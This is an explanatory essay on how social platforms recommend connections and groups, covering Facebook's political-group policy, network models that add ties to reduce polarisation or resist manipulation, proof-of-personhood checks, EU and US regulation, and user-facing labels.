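Days before the 2020 election, Facebook temporarily stopped recommending political groups and all new groups, NDTV reported. The news site The Markup checked this with a panel of more than 1,900 volunteers who shared what Facebook showed them. It reported in *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) that 12 of the 100 groups Facebook recommended most to the panel in December were political. Facebook blamed technical problems. Mark Zuckerberg made the policy permanent and worldwide in January 2021. By June,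 Facebook was recommending political groups less often but had not stopped, the site reported in *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021).

The policy therefore seems to have reduced suggestions without ending them. It did not prevent the growth of the Stop the Steal groups, which came mainly through invitations. It also hid honest groups, so a new campaign to save a hospital, however moderate, would have had to find its members without Facebook's help.

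One advantage of such a simple rule is that outsiders can check it. If Facebook had promised to recommend political groups "fairly", a panel of volunteers could hardly have shown that it was breaking the promise. But someone still has to decide which groups are political. When Instagram began recommending political posts again in January 2025, its head, Adam Mosseri, said it had "proven impractical to draw a red line" around political content (The Washington Times, 2025).

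Zuckerberg announced the wider change that month, saying "We're bringing back civic content" (Combs, 2025, *How Meta's content moderation changes will put more politics in your feed*). At that time, Meta's *Approach to political content* did not list group suggestions among the places where political content might appear, but by September 2025 its *Our Approach to Political Content* included "Groups You Should Join". Users can adjust how much political content they see, but Meta has dropped its permanent ban on recommending political groups.

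Meta kept its freeze on new political advertisements in the final week before the 2026 midterm elections (Greenwood, 2026, *Meta Is Freezing Political Ads Before Election Day*). The freeze limits last-minute messages but has little effect on who joins which group.

### Suggesting ties that make a network harder to sway

A platform could suggest connections that make people less divided or harder to manipulate, instead of withholding suggestions. Rácz and Rigobon (2022) tested this idea in *Towards Consensus* using the Friedkin-Johnsen model, where people's opinions drift towards those of their contacts. They added one tie for every two members of a network and measured how much polarisation fell.

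| Network | Random new ties | Ties across the network's weakest division | Ties between people who disagree most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 548 Twitter users | 39% | 55% | 87% |
| 556 Reddit users | 34% | 75% | 89% |
| 1,222 US political blogs | 40% | 59% | 78% |

The method in the third column of the table does not need to know anyone's opinion. It looks for the place where the network comes closest to splitting in two and connects people on either side. Rácz and Rigobon proved that this also protects against an adversary who can change private opinions. If R is the largest total of squared distances from the average opinion that the adversary can create, the worst polarisation it can cause is

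R / (1 + λ)²

where λ measures how hard the network is to split and is zero when it is already in separate pieces. For two people with opinions 1 and 0, R is 0.5. A tie of strength 1 between them raises λ from 0 to 2, so the formula gives 0.5/9, the same 1/18 as the earlier calculation. On the Twitter network, the new ties raised λ from 0.44 to 2.05, which would cut the worst case by 78%.

No real person received any of these suggestions, and real people's opinions don't always move towards a new contact's, as they do in the model. When Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow a bot that reposted messages from the other political side, Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats did not change significantly. But in Ro'ee Levy's Facebook trial, news from the other side made people less hostile towards it.

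People also have to accept the ties. About 5% of users followed back an account from the opposing party in the 2021 Twitter trial. At that rate, adding the 274 new ties to the Twitter network would take about 5,500 suggestions, or ten per member.

Amelkin and Singh (2017) propose repairing a network after an attack by recommending new ties, in *Disabling External Influence in Social Networks via Edge Recommendation*. In their model, people keep averaging their contacts' opinions until the group agrees, and well-connected people have more influence on the result. Suppose Ada has ties to Ben, Cara and Dan, and Ben also has a tie to Cara. The four ties have eight ends, and Ada holds three of them, so she has three eighths of the influence. If all four people start with an opinion of 0.4 and an operator moves Ada to 0.8, the group will settle at 0.55. The platform can't change Ada's opinion,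 but it can recommend that Dan connect with Ben and Cara. If they connect, Ada's share of the influence falls to a quarter and the group settles at 0.5.

To do this, the platform has to know that there was an attack, and what everyone's opinion was before and after it. If Ada had changed her mind after reading a good article, the same introductions would weaken the effect of an honest argument. Amelkin and Singh call suggesting ties "the only legitimate opinion control tool available to us", but whoever uses it to restore the network's earlier opinions could also use it to promote new ones.

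This objection applies to every tool of this kind. Rácz also co-wrote the study of how an adversary could divide a network by capturing accounts, and both studies use the same model. A planner who connected like-minded people instead of people who disagree would tend to increase polarisation. An owner that has built the tool, collected users' opinions and accustomed users to its suggestions could change the goal without outsiders noticing.

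*Opinion Control under Adversarial Network Perturbation* (Li, Chen and Zhao, 2023) models an attacker who pushes some accounts' opinions at chosen users. The defender expects this and spends a limited budget on changing what people privately believe, to lower support for an idea considered dangerous to public security. A government could describe suppressing a protest movement in the same way.

*RePBublik* (Haddadan, Menghini and colleagues, 2021) raises fewer of these worries because it adds links between web pages, not people. It estimates how many clicks a reader who follows links at random would need to reach a page with a different view, then suggests links that reduce that number. On eight datasets it did so with fewer new links than earlier methods. A website's editor can add the links openly, and linking pages doesn't provoke the hostility that connecting people can. The method offers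 no protection against an operator who recruits people.

### Proving that an account is a person

Proof of personhood checks that each account belongs to a different person, ideally without revealing who that person is. If every account had to pass this check, an operator could not create thousands of them. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger identity signals among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation harder, but warn that "proof-of-human" checks have limits. Millions of people online have no identity papers, biometric checks such as face scans threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack a verified account.

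Earlier estimates suggested that 1,100 to 3,300 false accounts could win 100,000 ties. With a working identity check, the operator would have to rent that many identities from real people. At an assumed price of $20 each, 3,300 would cost $66,000, about two days of the Internet Research Agency's budget. Dealing with 3,300 people, any of whom might expose the operation, could be a bigger obstacle than the money. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest symbolic subscription fees, but at a dollar a month each, the same accounts would cost only $3,300 a month.

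Requiring real names would make rented identities easier to trace, but it would also expose dissidents and whistleblowers. South Korea required users of large websites to verify their identities from 2007. In 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of two Korean services, and the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement the next year. Schroeder and colleagues prefer to let verified people post anonymously and to recheck them from time to time. This protects dissidents from other users, but their protection from the state depends on who holds the records.

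A verification badge can help an operator if it implies more checking than the platform does. The European Commission fined X in 2025 partly because users could buy a "verified" mark without X properly checking who they were.

Even a perfect check that accounts belong to real people would have missed much of what happened in the recorded cases, because real people filled the Stop the Steal groups and real Americans unknowingly worked for the Internet Research Agency. Nor would it stop a platform's owner, who can change who connects with whom without using any accounts.

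### What the law can reach

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating owners. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must:

- explain the main criteria their recommenders use
- offer a version of each recommender that doesn't profile the user
- assess the risks their design poses to elections and public debate, reduce them, and submit to independent audits
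- give approved researchers access to data for studying those risks.

The Act defines a recommender as any system that suggests or ranks information, which probably includes systems that suggest whom to follow. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request a platform's internal data. Records of which suggestions led to which ties could reveal a rule that kept tenants and shopkeepers apart, but also private friendships, so access has to be narrow and secure.

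The right to a feed without profiling is less useful than it sounds, because people who switch the algorithm off probably keep following the accounts it led them to. But the right could help auditors compare users of the two kinds of feed, as the 2023 experiment on X did.

Enforcement has been slow and has mostly concerned other matters. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later over its verification badges, its advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to fix the violations (BSS, 2026, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*). X has six months to comply (Novinky.cz, 2026, *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X*), which runs into January 2027.

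The Commission has also begun to demand changes to recommenders themselves. In July 2026 it said that Facebook and Instagram broke the law through addictive design, including personalised recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026). In November it told TikTok to change its feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Sarah K's review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), found that the year's enforcement centred on children's safety and addictive design. These cases show that a regulator can make an owner change its software, but they don't show whether it could detect a political bias in which people the software introduces to each other.

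In January 2025, the European Commission ordered X to preserve internal documents about changes to its recommender for the rest of the year. Such an order would make it risky for a platform's owner to alter its suggestions before an election and change them back afterwards.

EU rules on political advertising, which have applied since October 2025, do little to regulate who connects with whom. They require labels on political advertisements and restrict how advertisers target them, but they define political advertising as a kind of message. They would normally cover a paid advertisement urging people to join a party's group, but would not cover a system that recommends people to connect with and never mentions the group.

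Courts can act quickly, as one did in Brazil. On 10 October 2026, two weeks before the presidential run-off, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting his posts. Five days later the court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay about $98,000 a day, Wallace reports. Meta blamed technical errors and promised that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Prosecutors said Meta had still not properly explained how its AI treated each candidate.

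A sitting president had asked for the order, so the same speed could be dangerous under a government that controlled its courts. In this case, his opponent's campaign joined the proceedings with its own complaints. Schroeder and colleagues warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

The United States has no federal law comparable to the Digital Services Act. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show, so a law requiring politically balanced suggestions would probably face a challenge. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business or face a ban. It restricts who may own a recommender but leaves an American owner free to favour one side.

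The November 2026 elections may bring more scrutiny before they bring new law. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Before the vote, *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections* (Hoffman, 2026) described the expected Democratic gains as a threat of closer attention to large technology companies. Democratic senators and state attorneys general had already questioned Meta about the No Kings suspension (IANS, 2026, *Meta faces scrutiny over political speech*). A new law would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Committees need neither to demand internal records, which are what outsiders most lack.

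Laws restrain outside operators mainly by making platforms look for them, because a foreign state's employees rarely appear in the courts of the country they target. The American case against the Internet Research Agency, for example, is unfinished.

### Would it help to tell people?

Users might resist manipulation if they knew who was behind a suggestion. Labelling the bots did not make their offers to cut ties less effective in the cooperation game, where players could judge each contact for themselves, but obvious bots did much worse on Twitter. Knowing the source might matter more for political claims, which are often hard to check, as when a tenant hears that a shopkeeper has been insulting her.

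A useful notice would give people information they could act on, such as that the person inviting them to a group runs six others with the same aim or has sent 400 invitations that week. Facebook had this kind of information about the Stop the Steal inviters and could have shown it without blocking anyone. Honest organisers might find such a notice slightly embarrassing, but most could explain their activity. Nobody appears to have tested whether these notices change who joins.

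Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them. They acknowledge that swarms could abuse the system by falsely reporting legitimate opponents. The shields would also do little about a friendly private message that introduces two strangers, because they would assess posts.

Labels cannot help when a platform leaves someone out of its suggestions. The platform could let users ask why it had not suggested a particular person, but the tenant would first have to know that the shopkeeper existed.
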